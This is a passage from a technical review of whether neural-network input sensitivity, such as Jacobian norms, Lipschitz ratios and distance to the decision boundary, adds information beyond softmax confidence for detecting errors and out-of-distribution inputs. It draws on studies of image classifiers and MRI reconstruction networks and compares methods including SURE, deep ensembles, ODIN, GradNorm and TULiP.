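Qin and colleagues then used distance to correct the overconfidence. Label smoothing trains a network towards a target such as 0.95 for the true class instead of 1. They adjusted the amount of smoothing separately for each distance group, based on how overconfident the network was on validation images at a similar distance. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 2.5 to 0.6 percentage points. The same procedure with a single group for all images reduced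 it only to 1.2. Using distance helped less on CIFAR-100, where the error was 2.3 points with distance groups and 2.7 with a single group.

So distance carries some information about overconfidence, at least during training. Confidence could not have been used to form those groups, because a network's confidence is close to 100% on nearly all of its training images. It is still unclear whether distance adds information beyond confidence on new images, because those near the boundary also have lower confidence. Showing that it does would require comparing near and distant images with the same confidence, which Qin and colleagues did not do.

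In all the classifier experiments, errors are more common where the answer is easy to change, even though the experiments use quite different measures. Novak and colleagues average sensitivity over all directions and measure it after softmax. Liu and colleagues prove a minimum distance to the decision boundary, and the other two groups estimate that distance with gradients or attacks. Only Yan and Weng directly compare their measure with confidence as a way to detect errors, and the result varies by data set.

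Some papers on robustness and reliability do not study sensitivity to changes in the input. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) define robustness as the amount of uncertainty about the model that a prediction could withstand, rather than as a distance between inputs. They find that this measure can compete with uncertainty scores and that combining the two works better still.

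### Reconstructed scans

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, known as k-space data, from which software reconstructs an image. This task has no decision boundary, and errors are a matter of degree. Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether sensitivity indicates the size of the error in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*. They trained AUTOMAP, a network that turns k-space data into images, on 50,000 brain images.

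For each test scan, they reconstructed the image from the original data and again with random noise added to the data, then divided the size of the change in the image by the size of the noise. They call this ratio the local Lipschitz value, but testing one random direction does not give the local Lipschitz constant. Under the linearization, the ratio is close to the Jacobian's Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of inputs, so it measures typical rather than worst-case sensitivity.

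The table gives the rank correlation between this ratio and the mean absolute error of the reconstruction, with 5,000 images in each test. A U-Net is a convolutional network that takes an image and returns a corrected one.

| Network and task | Test images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP, MRI reconstruction | brain | 0.85 |
| U-Net, removing noise from MRI images | brain | 0.71 |
| U-Net, CT reconstruction from a quarter of the views | brain | 0.77 |
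| AUTOMAP, MRI reconstruction | knee | 0.44 |

The first figure was measured with 5% noise and falls only to 0.81 with 20% noise. For the CT result, Bhutto and colleagues simulated X-ray measurements from the same collection of brain MRI images instead of using real CT scans. The result therefore shows that the relationship extends to another task, but it doesn't test the relationship on another kind of patient data.

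Error propagation helps explain both the high correlations and the low one. The inputs to the U-Nets already contained 10% noise, and Bhutto and colleagues measured the ratio by raising the noise to 15%. Where a network passes on more of the added noise, it probably also passes on more of the original noise, which is part of the error. The knee scans had another source of error, because AUTOMAP was trained only on brain scans. That error belongs to the second bracket of the earlier equation, which the response to noise does not measure.

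Some knee images had a ratio below 0.6 and an error above 0.023, so a check based on the ratio could have passed them as reliable. These images were unusually bright and filled the whole frame. One possible explanation is that AUTOMAP's first layer uses tanh, which levels off for large inputs, so a very bright image could make the network both less sensitive and less accurate. Bhutto and colleagues see the images as evidence of a gap in their training data, which such examples could help fill.

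### Choosing which scans to refer

Bhutto and colleagues propose accepting a reconstruction if its ratio is below a threshold and otherwise reconstructing the scan with another method. To find the threshold, they remove validation images one at a time, starting with the highest ratio, and calculate the mean error and mean ratio of the remaining images after each removal. A radiologist decides what mean error is acceptable. The threshold is the mean ratio of the images that remain when their mean error reaches that level.

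The last step would refer too many scans because it sets the threshold at the mean ratio of the remaining scans instead of the ratio at which referrals stop. Suppose five scans have ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and referring the top two makes the mean error acceptable. The threshold should then lie between 0.6 and 0.8. But the mean ratio of the remaining three is 0.4, and a threshold of 0.4 would refer four of the five scans.

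Even with this correction, the procedure controls only the average error of the accepted images, so a few could still be badly wrong. The threshold also depends on the relationship between ratio and error in the validation images, and the knee results show how much that relationship can weaken for other scans.

### The 99.94% result

The Lipschitz ratio distinguished knee scans from brain scans with an AUROC of 87.77%. A second score, the variance of the output across four reconstructions with different random noise, reached 99.94%. The paper's abstract attributes the higher figure to a "local Lipschitz-based metric", so readers can easily mistake it for the ratio's result.

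The gap is surprising because the two scores are closely related. Under the linearization, the output variance is proportional to the variance of the added noise times the square of the ratio. If every scan received noise of the same size, the two scores would rank the scans almost identically. But Bhutto and colleagues set the noise as a percentage of the intensities in the input data. If they did this separately for each scan, the variance also depends on signal strength, which the ratio divides out. Part of the advantage may therefore come from intensity differences between the knee and brain data rather than from the network's sensitivity.

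### Adding the missing part of the error

With noise of a simple and known kind, one can estimate the whole error of a reconstruction without the true image. Suppose the input y is the true image plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each of its n pixels. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, then gives the expected mean squared error of the output f(y) as

‖y − f(y)‖²/n − σ² + (2σ²/n) · tr J.

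The trace, tr J, is the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries, which measure how strongly each output pixel responds to the same input pixel.

Two extreme networks show why all three terms are necessary. A network that returns its input unchanged has a first term of zero and a trace of n, so the estimate is σ², the variance of the noise it failed to remove. A network that returns the same brain image for every patient has a Jacobian of zero, so it would look perfectly reliable by sensitivity alone. It would not look perfectly reliable by SURE, because the first term measures how far that image is from the scan.

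Edupuganti, Mardani and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep MRI Reconstruction*, applied this method to knee scans in which the scanner had skipped many measurements. They chose SURE because the variance between possible reconstructions does not reveal their bias, the error they share. They did not know σ², so they assumed that the reconstruction was nearly correct and set σ² equal to the first term. The first two terms then cancel, which leaves σ² times the trace. (The standard formula has 2σ², but a constant factor does not affect the ranking.) For the network that always returns the same brain, this simplified estimate is zero, so it misses the bias that SURE was chosen to detect.

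*SUREMap* (Kitichotkul, Metzler and colleagues, 2020) raises a different objection, that the formula requires noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas skipping measurements produces errors with a visible structure. It instead uses approximate message passing, an iterative reconstruction algorithm designed so that the remaining error at each step behaves like Gaussian noise with known statistics. The resulting maps estimate the error without access to the true image, and they closely followed the true error when averaged over patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Smaller patches gave more detail but less accurate estimates.

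A classifier cannot use the same correction. SURE can detect bias because the input is a noisy version of the correct output, but a classifier's input, such as a photograph, is not a noisy version of its label.

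## What does sensitivity add to other uncertainty estimates?

Besides softmax confidence, several other methods estimate how uncertain a classifier's prediction is. A Jacobian sensitivity score is worth computing only if it finds errors that these methods miss, or finds the same errors with less computation.

### What the rivals measure and cost

Softmax confidence is the probability the model gives its answer. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, depends on all the probabilities and is highest when they are equal. The two can rank predictions differently. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher confidence than 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but also a higher entropy (0.95 against 0.69). This rarely matters in practice. On a ten-class problem, *ShiftGuard* found that the two rankings had a correlation of 1.000 after rounding.

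Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, chosen on labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. Dividing the toy model's logits of 2 and 1 by a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence from 0.73 to 0.62. With two classes, scaling cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, and with more classes it usually changes the ranking very little. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compared scaled and unscaled confidence on four data sets, and the AUROCs for detecting errors never differed by more than 0.001. Temperature scaling therefore gives better probabilities but hardly helps to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

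Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the network many times on the same input and averages the predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the gold standard, but it rates methods on calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, not on finding errors.

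Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of classes that is guaranteed to contain the true class at a chosen rate. Suppose an operator chooses 90% and has 99 labelled examples. For each example, the operator computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class, and takes the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.8, the set for a new input consists of all classes with a probability of at least 0.2. The guarantee holds on average for new inputs from the same source, so the sets may contain the true class much less often for difficult inputs.

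| Method | What it asks | What it needs beyond one run of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or entropy | How strongly does the model favour its answer? | nothing |
| Temperature scaling | The same, with better probabilities | labelled examples, once |
| Conformal prediction | Which classes remain plausible? | labelled examples, once |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Does the answer depend on particular neurons? | many more runs, often 50 |
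| Deep ensemble | Do separately trained networks agree? | several networks to train and run, often five |
| Linearized distance | How small a change to the input would alter the answer? | one backward pass and one more run |

The last row describes Yan and Weng's fast method, which estimates the slopes of all the margins by running the model once more a short step away.

Conformal prediction can also provide a guarantee about stability. Kalita and Singh applied mild changes, such as blur and JPEG compression, to unlabelled images and measured how far the logits moved. From this they calculated a margin large enough to make a changed prediction unlikely. Testing a new image then requires only its margin. They allowed at most 5% of images to pass this test and still change class, and the actual share never exceeded 0.3% in 84 runs. But only 23% of images passed. The model classified those images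 correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. Since the test is a threshold on the margin, the margin alone gives the same separation.

### Overlapping classes and missing data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The classes may overlap, so that even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong, or the model may have seen too little data to learn the right answer. Researchers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce only the epistemic kind. An ensemble can help to separate them, as in this example with four networks and two classes:

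| | Probabilities of class A | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the four predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Missing data | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both rows, so its confidence and entropy cannot distinguish them. The difference in the last column is the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this split is a modelling convention, because the same variation may count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the model and the features it uses.

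Input sensitivity can reflect overlap between classes, but only where the class probabilities change with the input. In the ideal Gaussian problem, the sensitivity of the probability, a·p(1 − p), is highest where the classes overlap most. But the best model for predicting a fair coin toss from a photograph of the coin taken before the toss outputs 0.5 for every photograph. Its Jacobian is therefore zero, even though any guess about the result is wrong half the time.

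Sensitivity also doesn't directly measure a lack of data. The model y = 3x has an input derivative of 3 both within the range of its training data and far outside it. Sensitivity and a lack of data are indirectly linked near decision boundaries, where Qin and colleagues found that predictions varied most between training runs.

It is not clear that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps detect errors. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the best ranking for selective prediction depends on how the operator measures loss. If every wrong answer counts equally, the matching measure is 1 minus the confidence of the averaged prediction, which doesn't require separating the two kinds. They found mutual information best for a different task, detecting OOD inputs.

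### A different input or a different model?

The linearized Laplace method estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single trained network. It asks whether a slightly different *model* would give a different answer, whereas the input Jacobian shows whether a slightly different *input* would. The calculation has five steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Measure how sharply the total training loss, including any penalty on large weights, curves around the trained weights. If changing a weight raises the loss steeply, the data determine that weight well. If the loss stays almost flat, many other values would have fitted nearly as well.
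3. Treat the weights as normally distributed around their trained values. Their covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.
4. For a new input, compute the parameter Jacobian P of the logits.
5. Approximate the covariance of the logits by P Σ Pᵀ. To get class probabilities, average the softmax over this spread of logits.

Step 5 has the same form as the error-propagation rule J S Jᵀ, with uncertain weights in place of uncertain inputs. The two can give very different results. Take the earlier model wx, now used as the single logit of a two-class classifier, and suppose that training gives w = 3 with a standard deviation of 1:

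| | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the logit from input noise of 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of the logit from the uncertain weight | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary confidence | 0.95 | almost exactly 1 |
| Confidence averaged over possible weights | 0.93 | 0.998 |

Input noise has the same effect on the logit in both columns, but uncertainty about the weight has ten times the effect at x = 10. The weight w also has about a 0.13% chance of being negative, which would reverse the answer for every positive x. The averaged confidence therefore never exceeds 99.87%, while ordinary confidence approaches 100% as x grows.

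For a network with a million weights, the matrix in step 2 has a trillion entries. Gillis and Trappenberg describe versions of the method that approximate the matrix or treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain, and they consider the last-layer versions the most practical. Last-layer versions need no backward pass, because the derivatives of a logit with respect to the last layer's weights are the outputs of the final hidden layer. Every version covers only the surroundings of one trained solution, whereas a deep ensemble can include solutions that are far apart.

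Input sensitivity can also be combined with weight perturbation. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds small disturbances to the weights and measures how much the input sensitivity varies.

### Detectors that use gradients

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) detects errors using gradients with respect to the weights. It blurs the image slightly, runs the network again and computes the training loss as if the original prediction were correct. For each layer, it sums the absolute values of the loss gradient. A logistic regression, trained on examples of right and wrong predictions, combines these sums into a probability of error.

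They compared GraN with LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), which examines how close an image's hidden-layer outputs are to those of its nearest neighbours among 100 training images. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. For the noise test, they added enough noise to correctly classified images to make the network misclassify half of them. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Data set | Ordinary errors: GraN | Ordinary errors: LID | Errors from noise: GraN | Errors from noise: LID |
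|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

GraN took 0.5% of LID's computing time on CIFAR-10, but the paper does not compare it with softmax confidence, which is already part of GraN's score. For the last layer's weights, the sum equals 2(1 − p) times the sum of the absolute outputs of the final hidden layer, where p is the probability of the original prediction on the blurred image. Low confidence therefore raises the score. Results from other papers cannot replace the missing comparison, because an AUROC depends on which errors a particular network makes.

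Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, propose another score based on the weights, the Fisher form. It measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights take a small step in the direction that most reduces the entropy. For two classes, their definition works out to

m² · [p(1 − p)]³ · ‖h‖⁴,

where m is the margin, p is the confidence and h is the margin's gradient with respect to the weights. If h stays the same, the score is about 170 times smaller at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.9. It is also zero at an exact tie, where the prediction is least certain.

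Martin and Elster tested whether the score can detect unusual inputs, rather than errors. They trained a network on photographs of six kinds of scene and inverted the green channel of the test images, which reduced its accuracy from about 80% to 30%. The AUROC for telling altered images from normal ones was 0.76 for the Fisher form and for an ensemble of five networks, 0.72 for dropout and 0.63 for ordinary entropy. In another test, they left dogs with dark backgrounds out of the training data, and the network classified 99% of such dogs as cats. These images looked less suspicious than the training images on every entropy score, including those from the ensemble and dropout. The Fisher form did much better at first, but its AUROC began to fall after about 15 rounds of training. By round 20, the network's average confidence on the unusual images was around 99%. The next section covers GradNorm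 and TULiP, two related methods that also target unusual inputs.

*TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) changes the input instead of the weights. It searches for a small change that makes the model as certain of its answer as possible, whereas an adversarial attack searches for one that makes the model abandon its answer. It then computes the cosine similarity between the final hidden layer's outputs before and after the change. A high value means that the original input already resembled one the model is sure about. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps and can take several seconds per image, so Harikumar and Rana consider it unsuitable for real-time use.

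Their main comparison reports the AURC, the selective risk averaged over all coverages, instead of the AUROC. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.011 for TRUST and 0.024 for dropout. On tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, it was 0.10 and 0.14, respectively. These figures also depend on accuracy, which differed between TRUST and dropout. The table omits plain softmax confidence for the same conventionally trained network. It includes SIRC, which combines softmax confidence with a measure of the hidden layer and had an AURC between 0.076 and 0.083. A random ranking would score about 0.079 for a network with that accuracy, so SIRC performed at chance level. This is hard to reconcile with its good results in the larger benchmark below. The fairest comparison uses a network trained with LogitNorm, a method that limits overconfidence. Adding TRUST to this network reduced the AURC from 0.009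 to 0.006.

### How often plain confidence wins

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from several research communities that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. Their tests used six image data sets and included corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method beat softmax confidence across this range. Methods for OOD detection did best on very different images, such as house numbers given to a model that recognizes animals and vehicles, but usually did worse on subtler changes.

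Dropout gave mixed results. On ordinary test images from wildlife cameras, averaging 50 dropout runs reduced a convolutional network's AURC from 0.062 to 0.053. For a vision transformer tested on tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, dropout raised the AURC to 0.304, from 0.063 with ordinary confidence. Jaeger and colleagues also found no clear sign that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty detect different kinds of failure.

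Rounding can make any rival of softmax confidence look better than it is. In one test, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded 82% of a vision transformer's CIFAR-10 confidences to exactly 1, which erased their order. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. A gradient score could therefore beat the rounded confidence just by recovering information lost to rounding. Fair comparisons need 64-bit softmax values or, more simply, the margin.

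Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran a newer benchmark with 19 existing methods and their own method, CANARY. They tested five ImageNet networks on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images, which gives 385 comparisons. This table shows how often some of the methods matched or beat softmax confidence on excess AURC, the AURC minus its best achievable value:

| Method | What it uses | Matched or beat confidence |
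|---|---|---|
| CANARY | confidence and unusual features for the predicted class | 382 of 385 |
| SIRC, best version | confidence and unusual features overall | 289 |
| TrustScore | nearby training examples of each class | 130 |
| fDBD | distance to the decision boundary in the final hidden layer | 53 |
| GEN | all the softmax probabilities | 12 |

The method closest to a sensitivity score is fDBD. Because the readout is linear, dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gives the exact distance to a boundary in the hidden layer. But the gradient for any pair of classes is the same for every input, so this distance doesn't account for how the hidden layer's sensitivity varies from image to image. fDBD had a higher average AUROC than confidence on two CIFAR-100 networks (0.801 vs. 0.792 on one and 0.800 vs. 0.787 on the other), but it usually did worse than confidence on ImageNet.

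CANARY's advantage is consistent but small. Its average AUROC was 0.8545 on one vision transformer, compared with 0.8537 for confidence, and 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, compared with 0.832. The gains were largest where confidence worked worst. Shin and Kim also explain that many promising scores add little because confidence already contains most of the same information. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, improved their feature score by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC when they used it alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

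### Adding sensitivity to confidence

The most direct test of whether sensitivity adds anything comes from Kalita and Singh. They applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score rewards predictions that keep the same class and a similar confidence. It uses actual changes to the image instead of a Jacobian, and it made predictions 8 to 15 times slower. On ordinary test images, it was worse at detecting errors than confidence in every group of networks:

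| Networks | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks, four data sets | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained transformers, four data sets | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

Combining the scores did not help either. Adding the share of unchanged predictions to a model that already used confidence and the margin raised its AUROC by 0.001, and adding the change in confidence as well lowered it by 0.001. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the share of unchanged predictions was no better than chance at finding errors (AUROC 0.508), while the margin had an AUROC of 0.773.

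Two inputs with the same confidence can differ greatly in how easily their predictions flip, as the earlier example with gradients of 4 and 16 showed. But this difference helps to find errors only if wrong predictions tend to be more sensitive than right ones *with the same margin*. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and compared how far the six changes moved the logits of right and wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, so the logits of wrong predictions moved hardly any further than those of right ones.

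Their test does not rule out a difference in the most sensitive direction, because mild everyday changes may not follow that direction. Yan and Weng search for a damaging direction when they compute their distance, and its results for selective prediction are better. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained by their own method, distance had a lower (better) AURC than confidence: 0.0016 against 0.0024 with a WideResNet, and 0.0036 against 0.0038 with a ResNet-110. On ImageNet, confidence had the better AURC, 0.065 against 0.072, and also the better AUROC. Yan and Weng did not test a combination of the two scores.

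Nobody has yet made the comparison needed to show what sensitivity adds to other uncertainty estimates. Neither of the two large benchmarks includes a score based on the input Jacobian, and none of these studies combines such a score with confidence and tests the result against an ensemble or dropout on the same errors. Such a test could build on a method called RED, described in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020). RED gives each prediction a target of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then trains a second model to predict the target minus the confidence. If sensitivity contains information that confidence lacks, adding it to the second model's inputs should improve that model's predictions on new data.

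Extra runs of the network may be more useful for improving the prediction than for measuring its stability. On the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions for flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. The confidence of this average had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single run.

Consistency did help where confidence was misleading, such as under adversarial attacks, which often make the model very confident in a wrong answer. When an attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, consistency distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it. In a test with a larger limit of 4/255, doing so lowered the AUROC of consistency to 0.09, but it also reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 6%.

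Noisy images are another such case. The networks were badly overconfident on them, and a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Adding consistency to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled images with the same type of noise. The gain was 0.067 when they fitted it on other corruptions that included other types of noise, and only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images. An operator would therefore need labelled examples of a similar problem in advance.

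## Can sensitivity reveal inputs unlike the training data?

Sensitivity doesn't necessarily rise outside the training data, as the model y = 3x showed. In ReLU networks, once an input is far enough from the data, moving it farther either leaves the scores discussed so far unchanged or makes the prediction look safer, which can give false reassurance.

### Far from the training data

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are only finitely many, the input eventually reaches a last region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is

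α(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ no longer change. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls away from the others at a constant rate. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf use this argument in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) to prove that confidence approaches 1 along almost every such line. The only condition is that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region.

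The vectors vₖ are the rows of the logit Jacobian, so this Jacobian also stops changing. As the confidence approaches 1, the Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks to zero and the linearized distance grows without limit.

For a one-dimensional example, take a two-class network whose training data lie between −2 and 2 and whose margin for class A over class B is

m(x) = 3·max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

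| x | Margin | Confidence | Sensitivity of the margin | Sensitivity of the probability | Linearized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.018 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.999994 | 1 | 0.000006 | 12 |
| 100 | 102 | almost exactly 1 | 1 | almost exactly 0 | 102 |

The training data contain nothing like x = 100, yet no score in the table gives a warning there. Temperature scaling only moves the problem farther from the training data. Dividing the margin by 10 still leaves a confidence of 0.99996 at x = 100.

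Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps prevent overconfidence by scaling up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for an MNIST network to 28 for an SVHN network. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, each network still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of its images.

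Photos of unfamiliar subjects are a milder test. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on that dataset's test images and 0.80 on photos of house numbers, and its confidence distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful scores for realistic inputs. The sensitivity ratio of Bhutto and colleagues also distinguished knee scans from brain scans, with an AUROC of 0.88.

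Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, even after the small changes that raised confidence most. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers to 0.98. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, stayed at about 0.85.

### ODIN: sensitivity as a sign of familiarity

ODIN, the detector proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses the input gradient in four steps:

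1. Divide the logits by a large temperature T, such as 1,000, and compute the softmax probability of the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of this probability with respect to the image.
3. Change every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability.
4. Run the network on the changed image, and flag the original if the new probability is below a threshold.

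Step 3 raises the log probability by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the paper's experiments, this sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 test images than for most OOD images, even when both started with the same probability. Step 3 therefore raises the scores of familiar images more, which widens the gap between the two groups.

At a high temperature, the log probability is approximately M/T minus a constant, where M is the average of the predicted class's logit minus each class's logit. ODIN therefore ranks images approximately by

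M + ε × (sum of the absolute entries of M's gradient).

The linearized distance also combines a margin with its gradient, but it divides by the gradient's length, so a steep gradient counts as a warning of error. In the other score, a steep gradient counts as a sign of familiarity. One plausible explanation is that a network learns to respond strongly to the features of its training classes, and an unfamiliar image has fewer of them. A monitor that treated every sensitive input as unfamiliar would have ranked many of these images in the wrong order.

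In published tests, ODIN detected clearly different images much better than plain confidence did, but it improved only slightly on new classes from the same source. With both methods set to accept 95% of normal images, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 passed 34.7% of cropped TinyImageNet images as normal using plain confidence and 4.3% using ODIN. For a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20, the share fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

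The ODIN paper chose T and ε separately for each OOD data set, using 1,000 images from that set. An operator would not usually have such images, so *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the method to choose ε using only normal images.

### GradNorm and two opposite explanations

GradNorm uses gradients with respect to the weights instead of the input. It calculates the training loss with a target that gives every class equal probability, computes the gradient for the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) expect a larger sum for inputs similar to the training data, because the network is more confident about them and a confident prediction is further from equal probabilities.

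Lee and AlRegib had earlier proposed nearly the same score for the opposite reason, according to *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung et al., 2022). Lee and AlRegib argued that a trained network already has the features it needs for familiar inputs, so unfamiliar inputs should require larger changes to the weights.

The algebra favours Huang and colleagues, at least for the last layer. There, GradNorm equals

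(sum of |hⱼ|) × (sum of |1/C − pₖ|),

where the hⱼ are the outputs of the final hidden layer, the pₖ are the class probabilities and C is the number of classes. The second factor is larger for confident predictions. If we use the predicted class as the target instead, the second factor becomes 2(1 − p), where p is the confidence, as in GraN. The order then reverses, as this ten-class example shows:

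| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.91, and 0.01 for each other class | 0.28, and 0.08 for each other class |
| Second factor, equal probabilities as the target | 1.62 | 0.36 |
| Second factor, predicted class as the target | 0.18 | 1.44 |

Huang and colleagues found the same reversal in their experiments. A large gradient can therefore indicate either a familiar or an unfamiliar input, depending on the loss.

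Igoe and colleagues tested whether gradients help detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They used all six ordered pairs of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with the first data set for training and the second as OOD data. The output factor alone had a mean AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for last-layer GradNorm and 0.892 for GradNorm with all the weights. Ordinary confidence reached 0.932, so GradNorm did worse than the simplest baseline on these data sets.

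These averages combine pairs with very different results. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.995 and the output factor alone had 0.948. The feature factor also helped on ImageNet, where GradNorm averaged 0.864 over four OOD data sets and the output factor alone averaged 0.816. But multiplying the feature factor by the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits) raised the average to 0.879. This product needs no gradient either, so Igoe and colleagues attribute GradNorm's success to its combination of features and outputs.

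Their result does not show that input Jacobians are redundant. GradNorm splits into two simple factors because the logits are linear in the last layer's weights. The input gradient depends on how the hidden layer changes with the input. Suppose a hidden layer has a single output, h = x³ − x. It is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the logits, the probabilities and last-layer GradNorm are the same for both inputs. But the derivative of h is −1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so the input Jacobian can distinguish them.

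The result suggests that when a Jacobian computed after softmax detects out-of-distribution inputs, researchers should test how well its softmax factor alone detects them before crediting the derivatives.

### TULiP: disturbing the weights

If someone disturbed a network partway through training, the rest of the training would largely correct the effect on inputs like the training data, but it might not correct it on other inputs. *TULiP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates, without retraining the network, how large the remaining effect could be.

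They replace the network by a straight-line approximation in its weights, which assumes that the parameter Jacobian stays nearly constant during training. Under this and other assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the remaining effect. The limit grows with the difference between the parameter Jacobian at the new input and the most similar one at a training example. Finding that example would require the training data, so they derive a substitute from the trained weights:

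1. Add small random noise to all the weights, run the network and record how far the logits move. Repeat this ten times. The average squared movement estimates the squared Frobenius norm of the parameter Jacobian.
2. Move the weights slightly further along the line from their average starting values to their trained values. If the logits change a lot, the input probably resembles the examples that shaped the weights, so the method subtracts a multiple of this change from the first estimate.
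3. Rescale the ten sets of disturbed logits so that their spread matches the combined estimate. Convert them to probabilities, average these and compute the entropy.

This takes 12 runs of the network, with no backward pass and, unlike the linearized Laplace method, no estimate of the loss's curvature.

The first step alone had an AUROC slightly above 0.5 on ImageNet, so OOD inputs had slightly larger parameter Jacobians. GradNorm's gradients show the opposite pattern, but they also depend on the probabilities and the chosen target, whereas the first step uses only the logits. Subtracting the change from the second step improved the AUROC for clearly different images by more than 15%.

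Zhang and colleagues tested the full method on OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates OOD images similar to the training data from clearly different ones. Each cell gives the AUROC for similar images, then for clearly different ones:

| Training data | Confidence | Entropy | ODIN | TULiP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.881 / 0.908 | 0.829 / 0.880 | 0.894 / 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.806 / 0.781 | 0.799 / 0.793 | 0.808 / 0.788 |
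| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.836 / 0.905 | 0.803 / 0.917 | 0.838 / 0.911 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.766 / 0.862 | 0.748 / 0.895 | 0.784 / 0.889 |

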